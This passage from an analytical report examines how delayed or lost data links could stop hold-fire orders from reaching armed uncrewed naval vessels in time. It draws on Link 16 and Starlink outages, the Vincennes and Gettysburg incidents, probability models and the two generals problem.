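A receipt confirms to the commander that the order has arrived. If none comes, the commander can repeat the order, try another radio or warn the coastguard boat directly. This works only if receipts are prompt, and Sorroche notes that Link 16's automatic receipts wait for an assigned slot like any other message. With slots every three seconds in both directions, a receipt should come back within about seven seconds of the order entering the queue. With slots every 12 seconds, it may take about 25 seconds, by which time the display may already show the vessel as lost.

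An order may have reached the vessel even if the commander gets no receipt. The receipt may have been lost or still be waiting for a slot, or the vessel may be under orders not to transmit. Suppose each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, independently of the others. Of 100 orders, on average 10 never reach the vessel. Of the 90 that do, 9 produce a receipt that gets lost on the way back. The commander is missing 19 receipts, and in 9 of those cases the vessel has the order. During an outage in both directions, all 100 receipts would be missing and the vessel would have none of the orders.

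A commander who gets no receipt should therefore assume the hold-fire order was lost and send it again. Repeating it does no harm, since a vessel that receives it twice still holds fire. Repeating an order to fire is riskier, because badly written software could launch a second missile. The commander also shouldn't wait for a receipt before repeating the hold-fire order. With slots 12 seconds apart, a receipt may arrive just too late for the next slot, so a commander who waits for it may not send the second copy until 24 seconds after the first. Repeating the order in every slot cuts that gap to 12 seconds.

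Acknowledging each receipt with another message doesn't remove the doubt, because a mathematical proof shows that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both ends certain. Link 16 has a message in which a weapon reports whether it has complied with a directive, which addresses the separate question of whether the launcher has stood down.

### Why links fail

Jamming drowns a signal in noise. Link 16 resists it by jumping between 51 frequencies about 77,000 times a second, so interference on a narrow band hits only fragments of a message. Strong enough interference over a wide band can still block the message. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Unmanned Systems in Integrating Cross-Domain Naval Fires* (2016) warned that potential adversaries had become much better at interfering with naval communications. It recommended using small uncrewed helicopters as Link 16 relays, in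 a network that could stretch 500 nautical miles or more.

A chain of relays works only if every connection in it works. With five relays there are six connections, and if each works 98 percent of the time independently of the others, the whole chain works only 89 percent of the time. Overlapping relays would make delivery more reliable by giving messages a second route.

Rain and cloud reduce the capacity of a satellite link, and *A Survey of Congestion Control Techniques and Data Link Protocols* points out that the same weather may affect many links at once. A second satellite terminal on the same vessel may therefore be a poorer backup than it appears.

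Battle damage can destroy an antenna or the only relay in range. Losing the central station stops a Link 11 network. Link 16 has no such station and can run for hours after losing the unit that sets its clock, but this doesn't help a vessel that has lost its own antenna.

Commanders sometimes cut transmissions on purpose, because an enemy can locate a ship by its radio signals. A vessel under emission silence can still receive a hold-fire order but can't acknowledge it. If the destroyer is silent too, someone has to decide to break that silence before it can send the order.

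Other outages come from the network's own settings. Link 16 shares its frequencies with air-navigation equipment, so each terminal monitors its own output and normally stops transmitting for up to 12 seconds if it exceeds the permitted limits. According to ADBR's *Tactical Data Link 16*, units most often fail to join the network because their users have loaded the wrong encryption key. Crews have trouble with these systems even when they are aboard to fix them, as the Link 16 faults on the cruiser Gettysburg showed.

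### Failures on uncrewed vessels

In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's low-orbit satellite network, cut off about two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels from their operators for almost an hour during a test off California. The outage stopped the test and left the boats bobbing in the water. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Marine Link, draws on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. It doesn't say whether the boats had been programmed to stop when they lost contact, or whether any of them was armed.

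Starlink had already caused trouble in tests in April 2025, when it struggled to provide a solid connection for several boats and flying drones at once because controlling them all used so much data. A Navy safety report concluded that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In the weeks before the August outage, connections dropped intermittently during another series of tests, and the cause was not immediately clear.

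Within about five months, the Navy's boats experienced an overloaded network, a series of short losses and a complete outage. A low-orbit network that normally delivers a message in a fraction of a second can still deliver nothing for an hour, which is longer than any of the engagements described earlier except a long cruise-missile flight. The August outage hit about two dozen boats at once, so a second Starlink terminal on each would not have helped. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told Reuters that the benefits of having the service everywhere were worth the vulnerability, but that judgement is easier to accept for a boat on patrol than for one that already has permission to fire.

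Two other accidents off California in the summer of 2025 had a different cause. David Jeans of Reuters reported in August that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test the month before. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

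A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. "External" might mean that the software ran somewhere else or only that another company had supplied it. In Jeans's account, the source doesn't blame a lost satellite or radio link or say that any of the boats was armed. On an armed vessel, a hold-fire order could fail at the same point if the radio received it and returned a receipt but the order never reached the software that controls the launcher.

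## How does a late or lost link spoil a firing solution?

A failed link can cause a mistaken shot even when nobody has ordered the vessel to hold fire. Suppose the vessel in the coastguard example can't detect the boat with its own radar and takes the track from the helicopter instead. The commander has authorised the vessel to fire only if the boat comes within 18 kilometres. When the link drops, the boat is about 19.5 kilometres away and closing at 18 metres a second. The vessel's software assumes that the boat keeps coming, so about 80 seconds later the predicted track reaches 18 kilometres and the vessel fires. If the boat stopped when the link dropped, it is still about 19.5 kilometres away, and the commander's condition for firing hasn't been met.

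### Firing on another unit's radar

A ship can hit a target that its own radar never detects. The US Navy does this with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network through which ships and aircraft share radar measurements. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article by staff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which conceived the system, explains the steps. A distant radar measures the target's range, bearing and elevation, and the network sends these raw measurements to every unit. Each unit's processor converts the measurements into that unit's coordinates and combines them into one track, giving more weight to the more accurate radars. The firing ship uses this track to steer a Standard Missile-2, an air-defence missile, and to point the radar beam that the missile needs for homing at the end of its flight.

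For such a shot, the network has to deliver the target's position, velocity and identity, along with the time of the measurement and the estimated error. The position is useful only if both units agree on where they are and which way they are facing. If the distant radar's bearing is off by one degree, a target 50 kilometres from that radar will appear almost 900 metres out of place.

The ship's computer uses the reported velocity to move the track forward between reports, and the time stamp to work out how far. If a message waits 12 seconds for its slot on Link 16 and the receiver counts from its arrival, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second is 3 kilometres from where the track shows it. The units' clocks must also agree, because a one-second difference misplaces the same aircraft by 250 metres. CEC units carry caesium clocks, which the network keeps within microseconds of each other.

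A track's error estimate helps determine which weapons can use it. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) explains that a good image may locate a target to within a metre, while radio or radar bearings may only place it within an ellipse one or two kilometres long. Both could appear on a display as the same symbol. Identity matters as much as position, and Captain Jon Garcia noted in a 2018 Navy briefing that units on the network need a common combat identification.

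CEC can cope with some lost connections. If one breaks, the other units change their transmission schedules and route data around the gap. If one radar stops contributing, the others keep the track going. A system with no other source must "coast" the track, or continue it along the last known course. It may then lose the target or fail to match its track with other units' reports. An uncrewed vessel that depends on a single relay for its target data would have to coast its tracks as soon as that relay failed.

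It is less clear how well the network would serve a distant uncrewed vessel. Grant, also of the Applied Physics Laboratory, wrote in 2002 that engineers still had to extend it to satellites and lower-quality data links, and that the main technical problem was using less accurate sensor data. The U.S. Navy now says CEC strengthens surface warfare as well as air defence. But according to DOT&E's *CEC*, a fiscal 2024 report from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, Navy testers conducted no operational test of the version on Aegis ships and expected to finish one in fiscal 2026.

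### The arithmetic of an old track

If a fire-control computer aims at the target's last reported position, the error is the target's speed *v* multiplied by the age *t* of the report:

error = *v* × *t*.

An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second therefore moves 1.25 kilometres in five seconds. Combat systems reduce this error by extrapolating, which means assuming that the target has kept the same course and speed. The prediction then goes wrong only if the target turns, speeds up or slows down. For short gaps, the error is roughly

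error = ½ × *a* × *t*²,

where *a* is the target's acceleration. If the aircraft starts a 3 g turn just after the last report, *a* is three times the acceleration of gravity, or 29.4 metres a second squared. After five seconds the error is ½ × 29.4 × 25, or about 370 metres. Because the age is squared, the advantage of extrapolating shrinks quickly as the report gets older.

| Age of the last report | Error without extrapolation | Error with extrapolation, during a 3 g turn |
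|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 250 m | 15 m |
| 5 s | 1.25 km | 370 m |
| 12 s | 3 km | 2.1 km |

The acceptable size of this error depends on the weapon. According to the National Research Council, air-defence missiles that home on their targets can work with initial errors of 100 to 1,000 metres. A close-in gun, the last defence against an incoming missile, is ineffective if the error exceeds about one metre. Data on a turning aircraft might therefore be good enough for some missiles when it is five seconds old, but would be too poor for any of them at 12 seconds.

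Ships move more slowly, but reports about them are often much older. A 30-knot ship covers about 9 kilometres in ten minutes. If it holds its course, extrapolation removes nearly all of that error. If it turned 90 degrees just after the last report, it is about 13 kilometres from the predicted position, so the computer would have done better to aim at the old one. (The formula with *t*² doesn't work over ten minutes because the ship finishes its turn long before then.)

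The report also keeps ageing while the missile flies, unless a link updates the missile. Near the end, the missile's own seeker can correct the aim, but only if the target is within the area it searches. Suppose that a seeker can detect ships up to 15 kilometres ahead and 20 degrees to either side. As the missile flies forward, it searches a strip of sea about 10 kilometres wide. Suppose also that a sensor last detected the target ten minutes before the search, travelling at 30 knots on an unknown course that it has held since. The target is now somewhere on a circle with a radius of 9.3 kilometres around the position where it was last detected, and there is a 37 percent chance that it is inside the strip.

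If the report was ten minutes old at launch and the missile flies 150 nautical miles at 250 metres a second without an update, the circle's radius grows to about 26 kilometres and the chance that the target is inside the strip falls to 12 percent.

The missile may then find a different ship. If other ships are scattered at random, averaging one per 200 square kilometres, the strip has about a 61 percent chance of containing at least one within the smaller circle and a 93 percent chance within the larger. With the older report, the missile is therefore far more likely to come across a bystander than its target. A wider search would make finding the target more likely but would also take in more bystanders. The missile could avoid attacking them only if it could tell ships apart, and the National Research Council reported in 2000 that the Navy had no weapon that could recognise its intended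 target.

Accurate position data doesn't prevent mistakes about what is at that position. The National Research Council notes that location data for a fixed target may be years old but its identification must be current, and cites NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as an example. At sea, a broken link can leave a ship with the wrong position and the wrong identity for a target.

### How a broken link confuses identities

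Units that combine incomplete pictures over tactical data links can end up with mismatched data and "dangerous misidentifications of targets", according to *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (2002). The software must first decide which reports belong to the same object. Suppose a ship's software treats two reports as the same aircraft if they are within 500 metres of each other. The ship's own radar reports the present position of an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, and the link delivers another unit's report from five seconds earlier. If the software doesn't correct for the delay, the reports are 1.25 kilometres apart and the display shows two aircraft. The designers could raise the limit to 1.5 kilometres, but two real aircraft flying a kilometre apart would then merge into one track.

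Duplicate tracks of one object are dangerous because they may have different labels. An operator could mark one as friendly while the other remains unknown, or order the vessel to hold fire on one track number while it still has permission to fire on the other. A merged track gives two objects a single label, so a friendly fighter chasing an attacker could appear as hostile.

An aircraft can also lose its friendly label when its own link fails. If its Link 16 terminal stops reporting its position and identity, a ship's radar can still detect it but can't tell whose it is. The software may keep the friendly label for a while, but if the radar track breaks and restarts, the new track may begin as unknown. Under weapons free, losing the label exposes the aircraft to attack, so weapons tight is safer here.

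Identification friend or foe (IFF) provides a separate check by querying an aircraft by radio and recognising friends by their coded reply. However, the cruiser Gettysburg still misidentified American fighters.

Track numbers can also move from one object to another. If two boats cross paths during an outage, the software may swap their numbers when reports resume, because each boat is now closer to the other's predicted position than to its own. Permission to fire on one number then applies to the wrong boat. This can also happen if the network reassigns a number to a new object while people still associate it with the old one.

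### USS Vincennes, 1988

A reused track number may have contributed to the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, fired two missiles at the airliner as it climbed out of Bandar Abbas on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter coming to attack, and just before firing he heard that it was descending. The ship's own radar data showed it climbing throughout.

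The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the shootdown from USS Vincennes's data tapes. Vincennes first reported the airliner over Link 11 as track 4474, but the track number changed to 4131 within about two minutes. The timeline also shows that the ship's Link 11 was off for 28 seconds, but does not connect this to the number change. When the airliner was between 20 and 25 nautical miles away, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. That number now belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots and 11,900 feet.

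Fogarty's team nevertheless concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred on Link 11, because no two objects had shared the number 4131. That does not rule out the possibility that somebody confused the airliner with the aircraft that had taken over the airliner's first number, 4474.

Rogers, the captain of Vincennes, later argued that this was what happened. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, set out his account after a series of interviews. According to Rogers, the frigate Sides also reported the airliner, briefly dropped off the link, and reported it again as track 4131 after rejoining. The Aegis computer on Vincennes matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474, without alerting anyone.

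Meanwhile, the destroyer Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, had given the track number 4474 to a descending American A-6 attack aircraft. When the British ship Manchester joined the link, it brought that track into the cruiser's network. Rogers then asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, so the console showed the A-6's descent.

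Some of the official data support this account, confirming that track number 4474 had been reassigned to a distant aircraft and that an operator looked it up at about the time Rogers describes. After the shootdown, Vincennes reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, close to the other aircraft's 448 knots but well above the airliner's speed, which the ship's system recorded as no more than about 385 knots. Dotterway compared the recorded data with the crew's recollections and also concluded that two aircraft were involved.

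But the account relies heavily on the captain whose decision was in question, and the official timeline doesn't show that the A-6's data reached Rogers. A five-second look at another track also can't by itself explain why one crew member kept reporting a falling altitude as the airliner came closer. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, presents the mix-up as fact, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

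Rogers called the track number only part of the explanation. The crew had already identified the airliner as an F-14 because of a separate IFF mistake. An operator had selected the airliner's track, but the equipment kept receiving signals from near the airfield after the airliner had left, and it picked up a military code that probably came from an aircraft on the ground. Any confusion over 4474 came about two minutes later, so at most it strengthened the crew's belief.

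The US Department of Defense inquiry suggested that stress had led the crew member who reported the descent to distort the data unconsciously to fit an expected attack, and that this person might have confused range with altitude. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that fighters also used, was flying towards the ship and didn't answer radio warnings. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide, during a gun battle. Cox adds that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters while pursuing the gunboats.

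Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one piece of information was unlikely to have settled the matter.

The task force commander, who agreed to the engagement, had no usable real-time data link, so he couldn't check what Vincennes reported. A better link might have helped him, but it would not have conveyed doubts that nobody expressed. According to a US Naval Institute case study, David Carlson, the captain of Sides, judged that the aircraft, track 4131, was an airliner because it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Carlson assumed that Vincennes had better information and didn't send his assessment.

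By the time the operator looked up 4474, about two minutes before the missiles launched, a hold-fire order for that number would have applied to a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away. A crew might have realised which aircraft the order was meant to protect, but an uncrewed vessel whose software matched orders to targets by number alone would have continued to attack the airliner.

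## How likely is a shot after the order to hold fire?

There is no public record of how often hold-fire orders reach uncrewed vessels too late, so an estimate has to come from a model. The simplest model compares two times, both measured from the commander's decision to hold fire. *D* is the time until the order takes effect at the launcher, and *T* is the time until the point of no return. If *D* is longer than *T*, the shot goes ahead. In the coastguard example, *T* was about 50 seconds, and *D* was the rest of the outage plus the few seconds an order needs on a working link.

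A link's average delay is a poor guide to whether a hold-fire order will arrive in time. Suppose that 97 of every 100 orders take two seconds and the other three take a minute. The average is 3.7 seconds, well below a *T* of 20 seconds, but three orders in 100 still arrive too late. If engineers cut the usual delay to one second, the average falls to 2.8 seconds, but the same three orders are late. The risk depends on the chance of a delay longer than *T*, and once *T* exceeds the usual delay, that chance comes almost entirely from rare, long delays.

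### A worked example with one ship

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any military link. The link alternates between working periods, which average 10 minutes, and outages, which average 30 seconds. Both durations follow an exponential distribution, so short periods are more common than long ones, and how long an outage has lasted doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. The commander decides to hold fire at a random moment. The console repeats the order until the vessel receives it, and the order takes two seconds to arrive over a working link.

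The link is down for 30 seconds out of every 630 on average, so the chance that the decision falls in an outage is 4.8 percent. If it does, the order is late when the outage lasts more than another *T* − 2 seconds, because the order still needs two seconds once the link is back. For an exponential outage averaging 30 seconds, the chance of that is e^(−(*T* − 2)/30). Multiplying the two gives

P(late) = (30/630) × e^(−(*T* − 2)/30).

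| Time left, *T* | Chance that an outage in progress lasts too long | Chance that the order is late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 90% | 4.3% |
| 20 s | 55% | 2.6% |
| 60 s | 14% | 0.7% |

The formula leaves out the chance that the link fails during the two seconds the order takes. Including it would add about 0.3 percentage points to the first result and less to the others. The formula also applies only when *T* is at least two seconds, because with less time every order is late, even on a perfect link.

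These are the chances of a shot after a commander has decided to hold fire, not of a mistaken shot in any given engagement. If commanders reversed one approval in 100, always with 20 seconds left, the vessel would fire against orders about once in 3,800 approvals.

A faster radio that cuts the order's travel time from two seconds to one lowers the risk with 20 seconds' warning only from 2.6 to 2.5 percent. Making outages half as frequent lowers it to 1.3 percent, and making them half as long lowers it to 0.7 percent. Shorter outages help in two ways, since the firing decision is less likely to fall during one and the link is more likely to return in time. More warning also helps, but slowly. Each additional 21 seconds halves the risk, so reducing it to one in 1,000 takes nearly two minutes of warning in total.

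Two links that are down for the same share of the time can carry very different risks. Each link in the next table is down 4.8 percent of the time.

| Average outage | Average working period | Average delay | Late if *T* = 20 s | Late if *T* = 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 min | 2.1 s | 0.01% | almost never |
| 30 s | 10 min | 3.4 s | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 5 min | 100 min | 16 s | 4.5% | 3.9% |

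A navy that specifies only "95 percent availability" could therefore buy any of the three. With the last, the average delay is still under 20 seconds, but nearly every order sent during an outage arrives late.

An average value of *T* can mislead in the same way. Suppose the commander is equally likely to change their mind at any moment in the last minute before the point of no return. *T* then averages 30 seconds, and the formula gives 1.9 percent for that value. The true chance is 5.4 percent, and most of it comes from decisions made in the final two seconds, which no link could have delivered in time.

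### Measured outages

Commercial satellite links do much better than the model on a normal day. Fang, Zhao and colleagues recorded 3,755 outages over three months in 2023 on two Starlink terminals on the Pacific coast of North America (*Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations*, 2025). About 87 percent of the outages lasted less than two seconds and 2.7 percent lasted more than five. The longest was 31 seconds. Even if every outage over five seconds had lasted the full 31, an order with 20 seconds to spare would have arrived late less than once in 5,000 tries.

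Starlink also works well on ships. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports 44 outages in 83.5 hours on one ship near the Bahamas and 364 in 131.7 hours on another in the Adriatic. Most lasted about a second or less. One of the worse interruptions described happened in port at Dubrovnik, where a bridge probably blocked part of the terminal's view of the sky. The signal dropped sharply, and the link recovered only at the network's next scheduled change of satellite, eight seconds later.

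These measurements come from peacetime civilian use, and Fang and colleagues collected theirs on clear days. The measurements also miss the long outages that matter most when *T* is long. None of the outages that Fang and colleagues recorded could have delayed an order by a full minute, but the global Starlink failure of August 2025, which cut off the Navy's test boats for almost an hour, could have. If there is one hour-long outage in a year, a randomly timed order has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of falling within it. That chance is small, but it would be the entire risk for an order with a minute to spare, and three months of careful measurement could easily miss such an outage.

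Under the exponential model, if outages average 30 seconds, a 50-minute outage is also so improbable that it would practically never happen. Real links fail for several reasons, each with its own typical outage length, so an outage that has already lasted a minute is probably not one of the one-second kind and may last much longer. In the coastguard example, the link was already down with 50 seconds left. Under the model, the chance of a late order in that situation is 20 percent however long the link has been down, but a commander with a real link should consider a late order more likely the longer the outage lasts.

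### Ten ships about to fire

Suppose that ten vessels are each 20 seconds from the point of no return when the commander learns that their targets are friendly. Each hold-fire order has a 2.6 percent chance of being late. If every vessel has its own link and the links fail independently, the chance that all ten orders arrive in time is 0.974 to the tenth power, or about 77 percent. The chance that at least one vessel fires is therefore about 23 percent.

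If all ten ships depend on one satellite link, it returns in time either for all of them or for none. The chance that any ship fires therefore stays at 2.6 percent, but if one fires, all ten do.

| | Ten independent links | One shared link |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vessel fires | 23% | 2.6% |
| At least three fire | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| All ten fire | practically never | 2.6% |
| Average number firing | 0.26 | 0.26 |

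The average number of unwanted shots is the same in both columns, so which arrangement is worse depends on what a mistake would do. If a single missile could start a war, the independent links are more dangerous because they make an incident nine times as likely. The shared link may be worse if the friendly ships could shoot down one missile but not ten.

Actual fleets would fall between these extremes. If half of the 2.6 percent came from a shared satellite and half from faults on individual vessels, there would be about a 13 percent chance of at least one shot and a 1.3 percent chance that all ten vessels fire. Bridges, broken antennas and faulty terminals affect one vessel at a time, but weather affects nearby vessels together, since those a few miles apart could be under the same storm. *Mapping the Storm* (2026) documents a complete loss of service at one Starlink terminal during a thunderstorm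 with heavy rain.

A second link on each vessel reduces the risk only to the extent that the two links fail independently. If they were fully independent and each had the outages assumed in the model, both would deliver the order too late only 0.07 percent of the time. Cruise ships get part of this benefit by connecting several terminals to one router, and Zhao and colleagues found that an outage at one terminal need not interrupt a passenger's connection. A failure of the whole network, like the one in August 2025, removes the benefit, even in a network that has close to 10,000 satellites, according to Marine Link.

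### Why combat raises the risk

The model assumes that the commander's decision to hold fire is independent of the state of the link. In combat, hold-fire orders and link loss are likely to occur together, in which case 4.8 percent is too low.

An outage can create the need for a hold-fire order, for instance if the coastguard boat stops just after the link drops. Suppose a commander is therefore five times as likely to need a hold-fire order in a given second of an outage as in a second when the link works. One in five hold-fire decisions would then fall in an outage, rather than one in 21, and with 20 seconds left the chance of a late order would rise from 2.6 to 11 percent.

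Enemy jamming makes outages more likely to coincide with hold-fire decisions, because an enemy has most reason to jam when vessels are preparing to fire and need fresh target data. If jamming means that the link is down for half of all hold-fire decisions, 27 percent of orders are late if outages still average 30 seconds, and 47 percent are late if they average five minutes. A jammer that switches on before the decision and stays on past the point of no return keeps every order from arriving in time. If it covers the whole formation, the vessels' links also no longer fail independently.

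Friendly traffic can have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues found that outages became 150 percent more frequent during peak internet hours, and Starlink performed poorly in the Navy's tests when several vehicles needed it at once. Traffic would also peak in a battle in which every vessel is sending video and requesting orders.

In autumn 2026, Ukrainian forces lost satellite links they needed for combat. UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained how restrictions on Starlink's operation* (2026) reports that Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began cutting out on fast-moving drones on the night of 14 October. At 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, a drone could lose its connection for 10 to 20 seconds while it flew on, which would use up half to all of a 20-second *T*. In November the outages returned along the entire front line. A Ukrainian official told Axios that restrictions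 affected 10 percent of missions on the first day and 50 percent on the second, and that all missions failed on the third (Ravid, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*, 2026).

President Zelensky called the November disruptions "systematic speed restrictions" and said they weren't random errors. SpaceX representatives blamed technical issues, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*. On either explanation, many drones had trouble at once, and when they had it depended partly on their speed. A boat doing 35 knots, or 65 kilometres an hour, would have been just below the range of speeds at which UNN reports disruptions. But a navy that estimated its outage rate from slow patrols could still underestimate the rate during attacks, since its vessels might lose the link mainly then.

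The 2.6 percent estimate is therefore most useful for comparing designs. It is probably too high for a peacetime patrol with a good commercial link and could be far too low for a battle against a capable jammer.

### The two generals problem

If an order to hold fire might get lost, the commander will want confirmation that it arrived, and the vessel might then need confirmation that its reply arrived. A result in computer science shows that no number of these confirmations can make both sides certain that they agree. Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof.

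Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either army will lose if it attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. They have not agreed on a plan, so without a message neither will attack. Each will attack only if he is sure that the other will too.

The proof starts by supposing that some plan does work and then shows that this leads to a contradiction:

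1. Among all the plans that guarantee a joint attack, take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages.
2. Consider the last message in that plan. Its sender gets no reply to it, so the sender can't tell whether it arrived and must attack in either case.
3. The plan guarantees that if one general attacks, so does the other. The receiver must therefore attack even if the last message never arrives.
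4. The last message is then unnecessary, and the plan works with one message fewer. But the plan was supposed to need the fewest possible.
5. The only escape would be a plan that needs no messages at all. In that case the second general has never heard of the attack and won't join it. So no plan works.

Adding more acknowledgements doesn't help, because the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived. The result holds even when every messenger gets through, since the generals can't know in advance that this will happen. Halpern and Moses prove that relaxing the timing doesn't help either, because no plan can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow.

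### What the commander can conclude from silence

The theorem applies to actions that make sense only if both sides take them. Suppose a vessel is protecting a convoy and the commander wants the destroyer to take over. The vessel should stand down only if the destroyer takes over, and the destroyer should take over only if the vessel stands down. No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that the convoy never has two defenders firing at once or none.

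A plain hold-fire order is easier because the vessel can obey it without confirming that the commander knows it arrived. The vessel should therefore stand down as soon as it receives the order. If it had to send a receipt and wait for the commander to confirm it, the order, receipt and confirmation would take six seconds, at two seconds each. A vessel due to fire five seconds after the order was sent would then fire even on a perfect link.

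The commander still can't be sure whether the vessel has the order, and the odds depend on how the link fails. In the earlier example, where single messages were lost at random, the vessel had the order in almost half the cases where no receipt came back. The odds are worse when the link fails in outages. In the model with 30-second outages, a receipt should arrive four seconds after the first transmission. If none has arrived by then, the chance that the vessel has the order is only about 12 percent, because in most such cases the link was already down when the commander sent the order.

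The commander should therefore repeat the order and avoid any action that is safe only if the vessel has stood down, such as telling the helicopter to land beside the coastguard boat.

### What the theorem doesn't rule out

The proof is about both sides being certain, but a commander mostly needs less than that. If a genuine receipt arrives, the commander knows that the vessel has the order. The vessel doesn't know whether its receipt arrived, but it doesn't need to.

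Halpern and Moses note that, given suitable odds of delivery, a plan can make it very likely that if one side acts, the other will too. If each copy of an order has an independent 10 percent chance of getting lost, sending three copies gives a 99.9 percent chance that at least one arrives. In the outage model, reaching the same 99.9 percent takes almost two minutes of repeating the order, because all copies sent during an outage are lost.

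Joint action is harder to secure when an opponent chooses which messages to block. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study this problem for two sides that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, *R*, and may use random numbers. In a method devised by Varghese and Lynch, one side secretly picks a number from 1 to *R* and sends it with its messages. Each side keeps a count of how far their knowledge of each other's knowledge has progressed, and acts only if it has learned the secret number and its count has reached that number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so one side acts alone only if the counts differ and the secret number equals the higher one. An opponent who can block messages but can't read them has a 1 in *R* chance of causing this.

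Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can guarantee a risk of disagreement below 1/*R* under these rules. With two-second rounds, 20 seconds allow ten rounds, so the destroyer and the vessel in the convoy example would face a 10 percent risk in the worst case. Reducing the risk to 1 percent would take 100 rounds, or more than three minutes.

The theorem also does not rule out rules that both sides agree on before the link fails. Its proof depends on the generals having no plan to attack if no message arrives. Two sides that share a clock and have agreed on a time can change what they do at that moment without exchanging further messages. Halpern and Moses point out that at five o'clock, everyone with access to the clock knows that it is five o'clock. While the link still works, a commander and a vessel could agree that permission to fire ends at a set time unless the commander renews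 it. The vessel would then stop firing at that time even if every later message was lost.

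## What happened when warships and missile batteries lost contact?

There is no publicly known case of an uncrewed ship firing after a commander ordered it to hold fire. This is little evidence that these ships are safe, because there is also no public record of a commander needing to give one that order. Even if uncrewed ships had obeyed 100 hold-fire orders in a row, their failure rate could be about 3 percent, since at that rate a run of 100 successes would happen about one time in 20. Such a run therefore wouldn't rule out the 2.6 percent failure rate that the outage model gave for an order with 20 seconds to spare.

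The closest comparisons are incidents in which crewed warships and missile batteries fired at friendly or civilian aircraft while a data link, radio or IFF system was faulty or missing. These incidents can help show which step between sensor and launcher failed, and whether an order to stop would have made a difference. They can't provide a failure rate for uncrewed ships, because people were at the consoles in every case.

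### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two Standard Missile-2s at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected, and rescuers recovered both of them. The other missile narrowly missed the second jet. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it. Accounts give the date as either 21 or 22 December because it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

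In December 2025 the Navy released a 152-page investigation with many passages blacked out. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw it, according to Marine Corps Times. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, uses the same report to reconstruct the night in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*. According to Shukla, Gettysburg was in charge of missile defence for the whole strike group, while officers aboard the carrier controlled the fighters. To shoot safely, the two crews therefore had to tell each other what they were doing.

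Gettysburg had deployed with known faults in three systems that help a crew tell friends from enemies: IFF, Link 16 and the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), the network for sharing radar measurements. According to Shukla, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF, in the week before the shootdown. A system working to specification should have had none. Mode 5 failed five more times in the last five hours before the shootdown, and each time the crew reset the equipment without reporting the problem to the strike group. The group's standing orders required every American ship to have a fully working IFF system, and its staff didn't know that Gettysburg lacked one.

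In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, investigators describe faults in which old IFF replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies didn't appear, and IFF data failed to match the tracks from CEC. The display could therefore seem to be working while showing the operator no sign that an aircraft was friendly.

Link 16 had been dropping out on Gettysburg for weeks. On the night of the shots, it failed at about 18:00 Zulu and came back just after 21:00, Marine Corps Times reports. The ship fired more than two hours later, so that outage can't have blocked an order to stop. The link may still have contributed to the mistake. Investigators listed a problem with Link 16's "PPLI" function among the ship's deficiencies, TWZ reports. Each unit on the network uses PPLI messages to send its own position and identity. If Gettysburg wasn't receiving or displaying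 them properly, friendly jets could have appeared without a friendly label even while the link was officially working.

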